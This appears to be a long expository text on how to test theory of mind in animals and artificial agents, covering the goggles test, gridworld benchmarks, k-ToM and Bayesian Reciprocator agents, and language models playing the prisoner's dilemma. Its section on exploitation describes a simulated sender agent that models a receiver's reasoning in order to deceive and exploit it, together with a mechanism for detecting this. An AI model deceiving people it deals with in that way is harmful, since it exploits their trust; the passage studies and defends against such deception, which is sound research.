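An animal that has lived among others for years could have learned rules about how they behave when something blocks their view. In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment, now called the goggles test, to rule out this kind of learning. The subject tries on unfamiliar goggles, or tries some other new barrier, and finds out whether it can see through them. It then meets another individual behind the same barrier. Because it has never watched anyone use the barrier, it can't have learned how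 others behave behind it and has to apply its own experience to the other individual.

Infants of 18 months have passed a version of the test with blindfolds. Chimpanzees did not distinguish see-through masks from opaque ones when begging from people or following people's gaze, but they did better when stealing food. In an experiment by Katja Karg and colleagues, described in the lecture slides *Nonhuman Mindreading*, a person would take the food away if she saw the chimpanzees approach. Two covers looked equally opaque from the chimpanzees' side, but they had learned beforehand that one was transparent. They preferred to steal from behind the opaque one.

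In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles test with a false-belief task in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape spent about five minutes in front of a white cloth barrier while an experimenter showed it objects and food beside the barrier and then behind it. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque. The other 24 had a mesh that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through from close up.

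On a later day, all the apes watched the same video while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An ape-like character hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches, and the man then goes behind the white barrier. The character moves the object to the other box, takes it out again and leaves with it. The man returns and reaches towards the midpoint between the boxes for six seconds. If the barrier is opaque, he should still believe that the object is in the original box, but if he could see through it, he knows that the object is gone.

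Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the original box than at the other one, while apes that had experienced the mesh showed no preference. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.033), but they did not differ on the other measure, which box they looked at first. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left a small sample of 13 in one group and 17 in the other for the main comparison. The opaque condition did replicate an earlier finding by the same research team.

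If the result holds, it excludes any rule that relies only on cues in the video, because both groups saw the same video. Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, reply that the apes needed to learn only some geometry. Using a procedure from Povinelli (2020), *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, they write out the reasoning that the experimenters attribute to an ape, delete every step that mentions seeing, and check whether the remaining steps still produce the behaviour. For an ape that had encountered the mesh, the remaining steps are roughly that the curtain does not come between things behind it and things in front of it, and that the actor is behind the curtain, so nothing comes between him and the boxes and he will act on where the object went.

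They also imagine apes that have examined an empty frame and then see it edge-on, with an actor on one side and a banana on the other. An ape with no concept of seeing could still work out that nothing separates the actor from the banana.

Kano and colleagues had already accepted that a rule of this kind could fit, writing that agents might search where they last had a line of sight "unobstructed by a learned property of a barrier". The two sides therefore largely agree about what the experiment leaves open. The objection succeeds against the claim that apes must have attributed their own experience of seeing to the actor, but it is weaker against the claim that they have a minimal theory of mind. Butterfill and Apperly's *encountering* is itself a relation between an agent and an object with nothing in the way. An ape that works out this relation from its own experience with a barrier, and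 then uses it to predict that a man will search the wrong box, is doing something very close to tracking registration.

Lurz and the psychologist Carla Krachun looked for a mental state whose effects a chimpanzee could not predict from geometry alone. They proposed putting two grapes in containers that distort their size, so that the larger grape looks smaller, and testing whether a chimpanzee expects a human competitor to reach for the grape that looks larger. A rule about lines of sight and real sizes would predict the wrong choice. Roche objects that a chimpanzee could notice how the grapes look to itself and expect competitors to take whichever looks larger, without attributing any mental state to them. *Nonhuman Mindreading* objects that looking large may be a property of the grape in its container, much as camouflage is a property of a moth. Each time the test is refined, a more refined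 rule can explain how a chimpanzee passes it, as Halina's argument would suggest.

Testers can easily build a goggles test for software. Suppose the focal agent first uses a blue message channel that works in one condition and silently drops every message in the other. It then watches a third agent use the blue channel to ask the partner for data, and the partner sends nothing. The scene is the same in both conditions, but only an agent that found the channel working should count the silence as a defection. An agent could still pass by following the rule "ignore silence on channels that drop messages", which concerns only the channel. To challenge that explanation, the tester has to check whether the same experience also changes other predictions, such as whether the partner will act surprised when someone mentions the request.

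### Competitive feeding in a gridworld

Derek Penn and Povinelli designed a stricter form of competitive feeding with several food buckets and at least eight test scenarios. Running it with animals would be laborious. In *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues rebuilt it as a gridworld, a simulated room of square tiles where simple agents move about. The focal agent first learns to fetch the larger of two treats while alone. It then meets a dominant opponent that has seen everything and always goes for the larger treat, so the focal agent learns to take the smaller one. Finally, it faces opponents that missed some of the events.

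The variations are designed to make particular behaviour rules fail. Both agents choose in private, so the focal agent cannot just avoid the box its opponent is heading for. With *n* boxes, the large treat is worth more than *n* times the small one, because otherwise always taking the small treat could be a good policy. Some tests have several opponents, each with its own blocked views, so an agent fails if it labels events "seen" or "unseen" as if all opponents shared one memory. Some opponents can miss an event because they are facing away, so a rule about closed doors is not enough. Others prefer small treats or empty boxes. The environment does not include a goggles test, which would need a first-person view and memory that lasts across sessions.

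*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) turned the environment into a benchmark with five boxes, 296 orders of events and 47,040 trials. In one of the harder trials, the large treat goes into a box while a wall blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then sees the small treat go into another box, but misses a swap between the two. Because the opponent has never seen the large treat, an agent following a rule such as "take the large treat if the opponent doesn't know about it" would go for the large treat. But the opponent will go to the box where it saw the small treat, which now holds the large one, and will get there first because it starts closer to the boxes. The focal agent should therefore take the small treat. Chimpanzees struggled with a simpler version in Hare and colleagues' third experiment. Once there were two pieces of food and the dominant knew about only one, they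 no longer distinguished what the dominant knew.

A small neural network with no special component for modelling others reached at least 97% accuracy when its training covered every kind of trial. A high score after full training is therefore useless as evidence of theory of mind, since the network may have memorised which box to choose in each situation. Michelson and colleagues then trained it on trials without an opponent and trials with a fully informed one. It did not generalise well to opponents that were ignorant or mistaken. In general, the networks did well on new trials if the right treat was the same size as in similar training trials, and badly otherwise. An agent would behave this way if it had learned to choose the large treat when alone and the small one when an opponent was present.

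Another possible explanation for the failure is that the network had never seen what an uninformed opponent does. In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda looked for the weak point by splitting the task into modules for what each agent sees, what it believes and which box it chooses. A hand-written program with these modules solved every trial. They then replaced one module at a time with a neural network trained on the simpler trials. The module for what the opponent sees generalised worst, with 40% to 52% accuracy on the hardest trials, where guessing gives 20%.

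They also tried making the agent use the same network for itself and its opponent, which is roughly what an ape has to do in the goggles test. This did not reliably help. One difficulty is that the focal agent always sees everything, so it never experiences being uninformed. Randomly blocking its view during training did not consistently solve the problem either. These were small networks that learned the task from scratch, so their scores are no guide to what a large language model would do. But the method of leaving some of the opponent's states out of training and then testing on them does carry over.

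### A partner that copies and a partner that tosses a coin

The same reasoning applies to dispositions. Suppose a partner is equally likely, before play begins, to be a reciprocator or a random player, and it then plays C, D, C, D, where C is cooperation and D is defection. A reciprocator opens with C with probability 0.9, and in each later round copies the focal agent's previous move with probability 0.9. A random player chooses C or D with equal probability every round.

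If the focal agent played D, C, D, C, the partner opened with C and then copied it three times out of three. A reciprocator would produce these moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, and a random player with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is a reciprocator is

0.656 / (0.656 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.913.

The focal agent has just cooperated, so the probability that the partner cooperates next is 0.913 × 0.9 + 0.087 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87.

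If the focal agent played C, D, C, C, the partner opened with C and then always played the opposite of the focal agent's previous move. A reciprocator would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009. The probability that the partner is a reciprocator falls to about 0.01, and the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round falls to about 0.51.

With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table, an agent earns more by cooperating with a reciprocator and defecting against a random player. Steady cooperation with a reciprocator earns an average of 2.7 a round, compared with 1.4 for steady defection. With a random player, cooperation earns 1.5 and defection 3. The last round is the same in both histories, and so is the number of times the partner cooperated. An agent that copies the partner's last move will therefore defect after both histories, while one that cooperates with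 anyone who has cooperated at least half the time will cooperate after both.

The histories are not perfectly matched, because the focal agent cooperated twice in one and three times in the other. C, D, D, C is a better comparison.

| Focal agent's moves | D, C, D, C | C, D, C, C | C, D, D, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the partner copied | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Probability of a reciprocator | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
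| Probability of C next | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Focal agent's total payoff | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The sequences D, C, D, C and C, D, D, C (D for defect, C for cooperate) have identical last two rounds, and each player makes each move the same number of times in both. Apart from the order of moves, they differ only in total payoff. A tester can make both totals 8 by changing the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to −1.

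However carefully the tester matches the histories, the focal agent could still tell them apart with a simple contingency table, which counts what the partner did after each of the focal agent's own moves. This table is the complementary rule for this example. If the focal agent plays D, C, D, C against a partner that copies it, the table will contain two defections that followed a defection and one cooperation that followed a cooperation. Matching cannot remove this pattern, because copying is what distinguishes the two kinds of partner.

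The tester therefore has to use a situation for which the table has no entries. Suppose the same two agents now share a server, and each can wait for the other or push in. An agent that has inferred that its partner reciprocates should expect a favour to be returned and might wait first, while one that has inferred that its partner plays at random has no reason to. If the new game is identical for both groups of focal agents, any difference in their opening moves must come from the earlier history. The tester should also let the agents learn beforehand, with other partners, that partners in this environment keep their habits from one game to the next. Otherwise a sensible agent might ignore what it learned about its partner in the first game.

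A more abstract table, with entries such as "help follows help", would pass this test. To challenge that table, the test could add a new kind of cue or require a prediction about how the partner treats somebody else. If one stored quantity handles all of these cases, the rule now contains an intervening variable.

### A design checklist

Before running each test, the tester should write down the rival rule precisely enough to work out what it would do on each trial. Trials where the rule and the inferred state lead to the same action can check that the agent understands the game, but they should not count as evidence of theory of mind. The checks below apply this to the reciprocator. No single check excludes every rule, so a tester needs all of them.

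| Check | What the tester does | Rival rule, stated in advance | Where the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched surface cues | Compares D, C, D, C with C, D, D, C, with equal payoffs | "Go by the last two rounds, or by how often the partner cooperates" | It gives the same prediction after both histories, when the probability of C should be 0.87 and 0.55 |
| Novel cues | Lets the agent learn in another task that partners with a green badge return favours, then introduces a badged stranger | "Go by this partner's past moves" | It has no past moves to use, when the agent should expect the stranger to return a favour |
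| Transfer | Moves both agents to the shared server | "Look up what this partner did after C and after D" | The table has no entry for waiting or pushing in |
| Changed hidden state | Keeps the history D, C, D, C and the partner's name, but reveals that the operator has replaced the program behind it with one drawn from the same two types | "Go by the moves made under this name" | It still expects C with probability 0.87, when the figure should return to 0.70 |

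## Comparison agents with and without a model of others

Before testing an unknown agent, a tester can program the rival rules, which have no model of the partner, and run the test on them and on agents that have one. Only the agents with a model should pass. If a rule also passes, the test doesn't require a model of the partner. If an agent with a correct model fails, the test either requires something else as well, such as a long memory, or provides too little evidence to identify the partner. Without these trial runs, a tester can't distinguish faults in the test from faults in the agent.

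Scores alone may not separate agents that model others from agents that don't. *Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which a caregiver hid food in the hand chosen by a computer, and a primate picked a hand. The 39 animals did well when the computer favoured one hand, but lost to two programs that learned from their choices. Simulations showed that an agent that only counts moves would score in much the same way as one that models the caregiver's beliefs but wrongly assumes that the caregiver wants to help. The researchers therefore fitted ten candidate models to each animal's sequence of choices, after checking on simulated data that their method could tell the models apart. Testers can fit models to an AI agent's choices in the same way.

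### Agents without a model

The simplest comparison agent chooses at random, perhaps with a bias towards one option. A frequency counter is slightly better because it predicts that its partner will make its most frequent past move. It can appear to judge partners well when their habits don't depend on anyone else's moves, but it misses reciprocity. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) also used sequence learners, which count what a partner does after each run of *n* of the partner's own moves. These can pick up an alternating pattern, but a longer memory requires much more learning because there are 2ⁿ possible runs.

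Many standard strategies consist of only four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) lists them in this order: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the agent defected, and both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 0.66, 1, 0.66), cooperates after about two in three of its partner's defections. Such strategies can imitate loyalty, punishment and forgiveness, but only in games where someone has labelled one move "cooperate" and the other "defect".

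Q-learning is a standard model-free method. The agent keeps a table with a value *Q* for each action *a* in each situation *s*, and after every move it corrects one entry:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, ·) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is the weight on future rewards. Suppose *s* is the agent's own last move, *γ* is 0.9 and the partner plays tit-for-tat, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. With enough practice, the table entries for a round after the agent cooperated approach 30 for cooperating and 29.3 for defecting. For a round after it defected, they approach 27 and 25.3. The agent learns to cooperate steadily and to return to cooperation after a mistake, as if it knew that its partner reciprocates. Against a constant defector, it learns to defect. But if the operator introduces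 a fine, the old entries stay in the table until the agent has experienced the new payoffs.

A still simpler reinforcement learner ignores the situation and moves the value of the chosen action towards the latest reward. With the adjusted payoffs that make both totals 8, initial values of zero and a learning rate of 0.5, it values defection 4.5 points above cooperation after D, C, D, C, but only 2.5 points above it after the matched history C, D, D, C. It therefore distinguishes the histories the wrong way round, favouring defection more strongly against the partner that probably reciprocates. A tester who checked only whether the agent behaved differently after the two histories would have passed it.

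### Recursive agents: k-ToM

The *k* in k-ToM is the depth of an agent's beliefs about beliefs. A 0-ToM agent tracks its partner's moves without attributing beliefs to it. A 1-ToM agent assumes that its partner is a 0-ToM agent, which has beliefs about what the 1-ToM agent will do. A 2-ToM agent allows for a 0-ToM or 1-ToM partner, and so on.

Take hide and seek with two places, numbered 0 and 1, in which the seeker wins by choosing the hider's place. A 0-ToM seeker stores an estimate *m* of the log-odds that the hider will choose place 1, and its uncertainty *v* about that estimate. Its prediction is *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Once it sees the hider's choice *a*, it updates both numbers:

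new *v* = 1 / [1/(*v* + *w*) + *p*(1 − *p*)]

new *m* = *m* + new *v* × (*a* − *p*)

The volatility *w* is how much the seeker expects the hider's habits to drift between rounds. The correction is large when the choice was surprising or the seeker was still unsure. With *w* at zero, the prediction settles on the hider's overall frequency, which makes 0-ToM a frequency counter. Suppose *m* starts at 0, *v* at 1 and *w* is 0.1. If the hider chooses place 1 twice, *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.61 and then to 0.68. (The full version also adjusts *p* for the remaining uncertainty.)

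Looking in place 1 is worth 2*p* − 1 more than looking in place 0. The seeker looks in place 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(2*p* − 1)/*β*)), where the temperature *β* controls how often it departs from the better option. If *β* is 0.2, that probability is now about 0.85.

A 1-ToM hider can run this whole calculation from the seeker's side. It knows its own past choices, works out what a 0-ToM seeker would have learned from them, and hides in place 0. It doesn't know the seeker's volatility and temperature, so it stores an estimate *θ* of the pair and a matrix *V* for its uncertainty about them. Let *f*(*θ*) be the log-odds that such a seeker looks in place 1, *q* the corresponding probability, and *W* the gradient of *f*, which measures how much each parameter affects the prediction. When the seeker chooses *a*, the hider updates:

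new *V* = [(*V* + *w*₁)⁻¹ + *q*(1 − *q*)*WW*ᵀ]⁻¹

new *θ* = *θ* + new *V* × *W* × (*a* − *q*)

where *w*₁ is the hider's own volatility setting. The form is the same as before, but a surprise now changes the hider's beliefs about how the seeker learns. As *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* explains, this is the general k-ToM rule for an agent that is certain its partner is 0-ToM. Deeper agents must also estimate the partner's level, and they give more weight to levels that predicted its last move well. Every level has the same two free parameters, so a deep agent doesn't fit the data better just because it has more of them.

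These agents choose for the current round only. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents of every depth defect, apart from occasional noise, because defection is the best response in any single round. The agents are therefore useful only in games where the best move depends on what they predict the other player will do.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated two such games with every pairing of levels 0 to 4. In hide and seek, the higher-level agent always won, though by less as the gap in levels grew. In "battle of the sexes", where players do best by coordinating, low-level agents gained from having higher-level partners, and no agent gained from going beyond level 2. Pairs of 0-ToM agents and pairs of 1-ToM agents failed to coordinate, but pairs of 2-ToM agents succeeded because one came to believe its partner was 0-ToM and the other that its partner was 1-ToM.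 Both were wrong about their partner's level but predicted its moves accurately.

*The Social Bayesian Brain* reports an experiment in which 26 people played against a biased random sequence and 0-, 1- and 2-ToM programs. They were told in one condition that they were playing hide and seek against other players, and in the other that they were choosing between slot machines. The feedback worked the same way in both. Over 60 trials, participants averaged 1.79 more right answers than wrong ones in hide and seek, but 1.28 fewer with the slot machines. The cover story made no difference against the random sequence, so motivation is unlikely to explain the gap. An AI agent may therefore fail a test because the test isn't presented as social. This is worth checking, since testers now also use k-ToM opponents with language models.

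"Influence learning," one of the candidate models in the primate study, falls between 0-ToM and 1-ToM. It counts the partner's moves, as 0-ToM does, then adjusts its prediction for the effect of its own last move on the partner. It doesn't represent beliefs about beliefs, but in hide and seek it beats 0-ToM and loses to 1-ToM. It most often described the apes best, with an estimated frequency of 50%, while simple reinforcement learning and win-stay lose-shift fitted the monkeys and lemurs better. Tests for a minimal theory of mind should include it as a comparison agent, because it shows whether they require more than influence learning.

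Even for artificial agents, moves alone give only limited evidence of whether an agent models others. A weighted sum of both players' past moves correctly predicted 86% of the choices of simulated 0-ToM agents and 72% for those with deeper theory of mind. Most rounds in an ordinary game therefore can't distinguish a recursive agent from one that follows a linear rule.

### ToMnet and ToMAGA

k-ToM agents come with their model of the partner built in. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn one in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). Their ToMnet watched simple agents move around gridworlds. One part of the network summarised an agent's past episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. It learned to predict that some agents would act on false beliefs about objects that had moved out of their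 sight. ToMnet was influential, but it is an awkward comparison agent. It only observes, and its designers specified where the summaries would be, not what they would represent, so its workings are partly unknown too.

ToMAGA (Theory of Mind Agent with Guilt Aversion) has more explicit beliefs. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues built it for the stag hunt in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In one version, they each get 40 if both hunt stag and 20 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

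The agent stores the probability that its partner's policy is cooperative, and a second probability for what the partner believes about the agent's policy. It uses the second to predict the partner's best response. With these payoffs, the agent predicts that the partner will hunt stag if it estimates that the partner believes the agent is more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag. A confidence score rises when such predictions are right and determines how much they count in later beliefs.

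The agent then adjusts its own reward for guilt. It estimates the payoff its partner expects and subtracts a penalty proportional to any shortfall. If both probabilities are 0.5, the expected payoff is 22.5. Hunting hare while the partner hunts stag leaves the partner 22.5 short, so with the researchers' guilt sensitivity of 200, the penalty is 4,500. Any sensitivity above 8 would make joint stag hunting the only pure-strategy equilibrium at these beliefs.

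Guilt penalties this large could produce cooperation without the partner model, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested guilt-averse agents that never updated their beliefs about what the partner believed. The full agents cooperated more, particularly when both players started out unlikely to cooperate. In a gridworld version that began near the hares, they also learned to cooperate faster. This is good evidence that the belief update helped. But the experiments don't test whether agents can detect a disposition, because after every episode the game gives both agents the correct label, "cooperative" or "uncooperative", for each other's policy. ToMAGA predicts the next label but never has to infer one from the partner's moves.

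### The Bayesian Reciprocator

The Bayesian Reciprocator does have to infer its partner's disposition. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave agent *i* the utility

*Uᵢ* = *Rᵢ* + Σⱼ *Rⱼ* × *Bᵢⱼ*

where *Rᵢ* is its own payoff, *Rⱼ* is the payoff of another player *j*, and *Bᵢⱼ* is the probability it gives to *j* having the same kind of utility function. In other words, it cares about others as far as it believes they would care about it. If it can pay a cost *c* to give one partner a benefit *b*, it does so when its belief *B* is above *c*/*b*. For a gift that costs 1 and is worth 3, the threshold is one third. If the cost rises to 2, the threshold rises to two thirds immediately, with no need for relearning.

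The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new *B*(*U*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *U*, *G*, *B*′) × *B*(*U*)

*P* is the probability that a player with utility *U* would choose action *a* in game *G*, given *B*′, that player's beliefs about the agent. It includes a small chance that any action was an accident. To avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, the agent assumes that both players know which events they have both seen, and uses the beliefs an outsider would form from those events.

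Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator who thinks Alice has a 0.5 probability of being a Reciprocator too, 0.25 of being selfish and 0.25 of being an unconditional altruist. Players do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. If Alice opens by refusing to give, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 0.09, and he refuses in turn. But suppose Bob had accidentally refused first. If Alice were a Reciprocator, she would now believe with probability 0.09 that Bob is one, and should refuse. When she does refuse, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator rises to 0.66, and he gives. Tit-for-tat would refuse in both cases.

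The Reciprocator played the Game Generator, which produces a new choice every time, with random costs, benefits and numbers of options and no labels for cooperation. Standard strategies can't play it. In simulated evolution, where players tend to copy those with higher payoffs, the Reciprocator became the most common type once each pair played at least three games. It identified selfish partners within a few interactions. It took longer to tell altruists from fellow Reciprocators, because both start by giving, but it did so faster when everyone could see how a player treated known selfish players. Testers can apply this by letting the focal agent watch a partner deal with a defector.

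In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator's competitors included the unconditional strategies, tit-for-tat and its generous variant, win-stay lose-shift, and an extortion strategy. Without the Reciprocator, cooperation collapsed once more than about one move in ten was accidental, but adding it let cooperation survive two to three times that error rate. The Reciprocator was also the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tried. It worked with the same settings whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, although the best older strategy was win-stay lose-shift in one version and Forgiver in the other.

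The Reciprocator had an advantage in the tournament because its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player it would meet. None of its rivals combined the same powers of inference with a selfish utility, so the results show the value of accurate inference and conditional concern for others together, but not how much each contributes.

### What a partner model does to cooperation

The benefit of modelling others is easier to isolate when partners already share a goal. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, compared two kinds of planning agent in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, where players collect, chop, cook and serve without communicating. Both kinds knew the recipes and could plan a route, but only one inferred which task each teammate was heading for and left it to them if they were closer. Teams of a human and an agent scored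 about 122 points more with this agent than with the other, in a game where a dish served immediately earned 150. Pairs of agents also did better with the inference than without it. But Lim and colleagues point out that a simple heuristic would explain the same decisions: if two players want the same task, the one further away should drop it. So although a game like this can measure whether an agent is a good teammate, it can't show that the agent attributes intentions.

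The benefit of modelling others also depends on how much changes from one game to the next. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) simulated players who traded coloured chips to reach goals on a board. Zero-order agents learned by association which offers others accept, while first-order agents considered what they would do in the other player's position. Modelling others helped little when the board, chips and goals stayed the same, and more when they changed. A test with one fixed game therefore gives an agent little reason to use a partner model, even if it has one.

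When interests conflict, thinking about the partner can reduce cooperation. *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, a workshop study by Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, tested six small language models from 2023 and 2024 in ten-round games. In one condition each model gave only its move, and in the other it also predicted its opponent's next move.

| Model | Cooperation, move only | Cooperation, move and prediction | Accuracy of predictions |
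|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3b | 35.9% | 7.8% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | 66.2% | 48.5% | 81% |
| Falcon-3-3b | 90.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 57.7% | 54.3% | 79% |
| Qwen-2-7b | 68.9% | 73.7% | 63% |
| Falcon-7b | 51.4% | 57.4% | 79% |

Gunal and colleagues summarise this as a fall in cooperation for the Llama and Falcon families, with Qwen remaining trusting. But in their figures, the smaller Qwen model cooperated less when it made predictions, and the larger Falcon model cooperated more. More cooperation was not always an improvement. After rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, the larger Qwen model cooperated again 95% of the time, up from 59%, and its total score fell from 841 to 686.

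Asking a language model for a prediction doesn't give it a model of its partner, and it also changed the answer format, which may itself have affected such small models. The three smallest also played one another, so their opponents changed along with the prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind in language models, and no evidence about today's models. It does fit what the stock strategies imply, since a selfish agent that recognises an unconditional cooperator should exploit it. The Reciprocator cooperates more because its utility favours cooperating with a suitable partner once its model has found one. A tester therefore shouldn't use the cooperation rate as a score for theory of mind.

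### Exploitation by deeper modellers

A model of others can even make an agent easier to exploit. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated a twelve-round game in which a sender offers a share of one unit of money and a receiver accepts or rejects it. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two start near zero and raise their offers after a rejection, up to a limit. The receiver infers the sender's type from the offers. It holds out for more if it thinks it can influence the sender, and accepts any offer if it thinks the sender is random.

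A deeper sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then cuts them sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the low ones do little to change the receiver's mind. Depending on its type, the deceptive sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of the sender types the receiver considers reasons about the receiver.

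Alon and colleagues added a detection mechanism, named after the Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ), that needs no model of the deceiver. After each round it makes two checks against every type on the receiver's list:

1. Are these offers typical of this type? For a random sender, the mechanism can check whether each offer appears about as often as it should. For types that react to the receiver, it simulates 200 sequences, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. Repetitive offers compress too well.
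2. Is the receiver's total income within the range that this type would normally produce?

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a grim trigger policy, which punishes the sender but also lowers the receiver's own payoff. The threat works because the sender reasons more deeply than the receiver and can foresee it. In the simulations, deceivers varied their offers and kept the receiver's income within the expected range, which narrowed the gap between the deceivers and the receiver.

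This protection can cost the receiver money. Strict settings sometimes flagged a genuinely random sender, and the receiver lost money by punishing it. Against a deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's income by more than half because the punishment ended an exchange that was unfair but profitable. The mechanism is also a useful control for testers, because a receiver using it can stop trusting a deceiver without modeling what the deceiver wants or believes. An agent's refusal to be exploited therefore doesn't prove that it understood the deception.

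### Matching agents to tests

No published agent fits every test. The Reciprocator is the best starting point for tests of disposition, but the tester has to give it the right list of partner types. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that visible tags could set its initial beliefs, which would let it use the green badge. It was built for partners whose types never change, so tests in which the operator replaces a partner also need a rule for resetting its beliefs about that partner. k-ToM agents suit tests of depth, and ToMAGA suits experiments on whether a partner model helps agents learn to cooperate.

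| Test | Agents that should fail | Agent that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matched histories | Tit-for-tat; frequency counter; simple reinforcement learner, which reverses the difference | Reciprocator with "reciprocator" and "random player" on its list |
| Stranger with a green badge | Any agent that learns only from that partner's moves | Reciprocator whose initial beliefs depend on the badge |
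| Move to the shared server | Stock strategies; Q-learner with no entries for the new game | Reciprocator that knows the new payoffs |
| Replaced partner program | Q-learner that keeps its old table | Reciprocator that returns to its initial beliefs |
| Hide and seek against a 1-ToM opponent | Reinforcement learner; 0-ToM; influence learner | 2-ToM |
| Identifying a deceptive sender's aim | Receiver with the aleph mechanism, which detects only that something is wrong | Receiver that models one level deeper than the sender |

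## Testing whether an agent detects defection and cooperation

In a repeated game, a tester can measure what an agent expects its partner to do, what the agent itself does, and how many points it earns. An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. It may predict its partner's moves but ignore those predictions, or it may score well from a habit that happens to suit the partners it meets.

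### Setting up the games

A test based on an agent's choices needs partners that call for different responses, and every simple rule should do badly against some of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it isn't enough to pair the agent sometimes with a partner that always cooperates and sometimes with one that always defects, because defecting throughout is the best response to both. An agent could get the highest possible score without noticing which partner it had met.

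A tester can check this by calculating regret, the payoff an agent loses by not playing the best response. The table gives the expected regret of three simple rules, with the same payoffs as before and games that last ten rounds on average. The random player tosses a coin every round.

| Partner | Best response earns | Regret of always cooperating | Regret of always defecting | Regret of tit-for-tat |
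|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Random player | 30 | 15 | 0 | 8.25 |
| Average | 30 | 9 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Always defecting has no regret if the test includes only the first two partners, and tit-for-tat has almost none if it includes only the middle three. Against all five, each rule loses about six points a game or more. Even an ideal learner will have some regret because it has to find out which partner it is playing, so the tester should also run a Bayesian agent that is given the list of partners and use its regret as the standard.

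The agent should not be able to recognise its partner, and preferably not the game either. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a suitable set-up. A language model plays thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of five fixed strategies. The prompt does not name the game or the strategy, and says only that there is a good chance of another round. The researchers also used this set-up to read the model's estimate of its partner after each sentence of its reasoning.

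Some partners should change mid-game, because an agent that classifies its partner once and never reconsiders can pass a test with fixed partners. But a fast reaction isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose a partner copies the focal agent's last move nine times in ten, and in each round there is a 5% chance that it permanently becomes a defector, which defects nine times in ten. After a long run of mutual cooperation, the partner defects. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has changed is only about 0.35, because a reciprocator also defects one time in ten after cooperation. If the focal agent cooperates again and the partner defects again, the probability rises to about 0.85. But if the focal agent retaliates at once, as tit-for-tat does, the partner's next defection is no evidence either way, because a reciprocator would now defect nine times in ten as well.

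For every game in which the partner switches from cooperating to defecting, the tester should run another in which the partner defects once by accident and then goes back to cooperating. An agent that weighs the evidence should give the partner another chance in both games, and stop cooperating only in the game where the partner has switched.

Asking a language model for a prediction can change how it plays, so the tester should collect predictions separately from moves, for example by copying the conversation before each round, asking one copy for a move and the other for a prediction, and continuing the game only from the copy that made the move. The prompt should also state the agent's aim, because an agent that recognises an unconditional cooperator and declines to exploit it will have a regret of 20 in the table above, even though it has detected the partner's disposition.

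### Scoring prediction, choice and payoff

Riemer and colleagues turned their distinction between literal and functional theory of mind into two measures. Over *T* rounds, the literal theory-of-mind loss is

*L* = *D*(*φ*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), *φ*(*â*₁, …, *â*_T))

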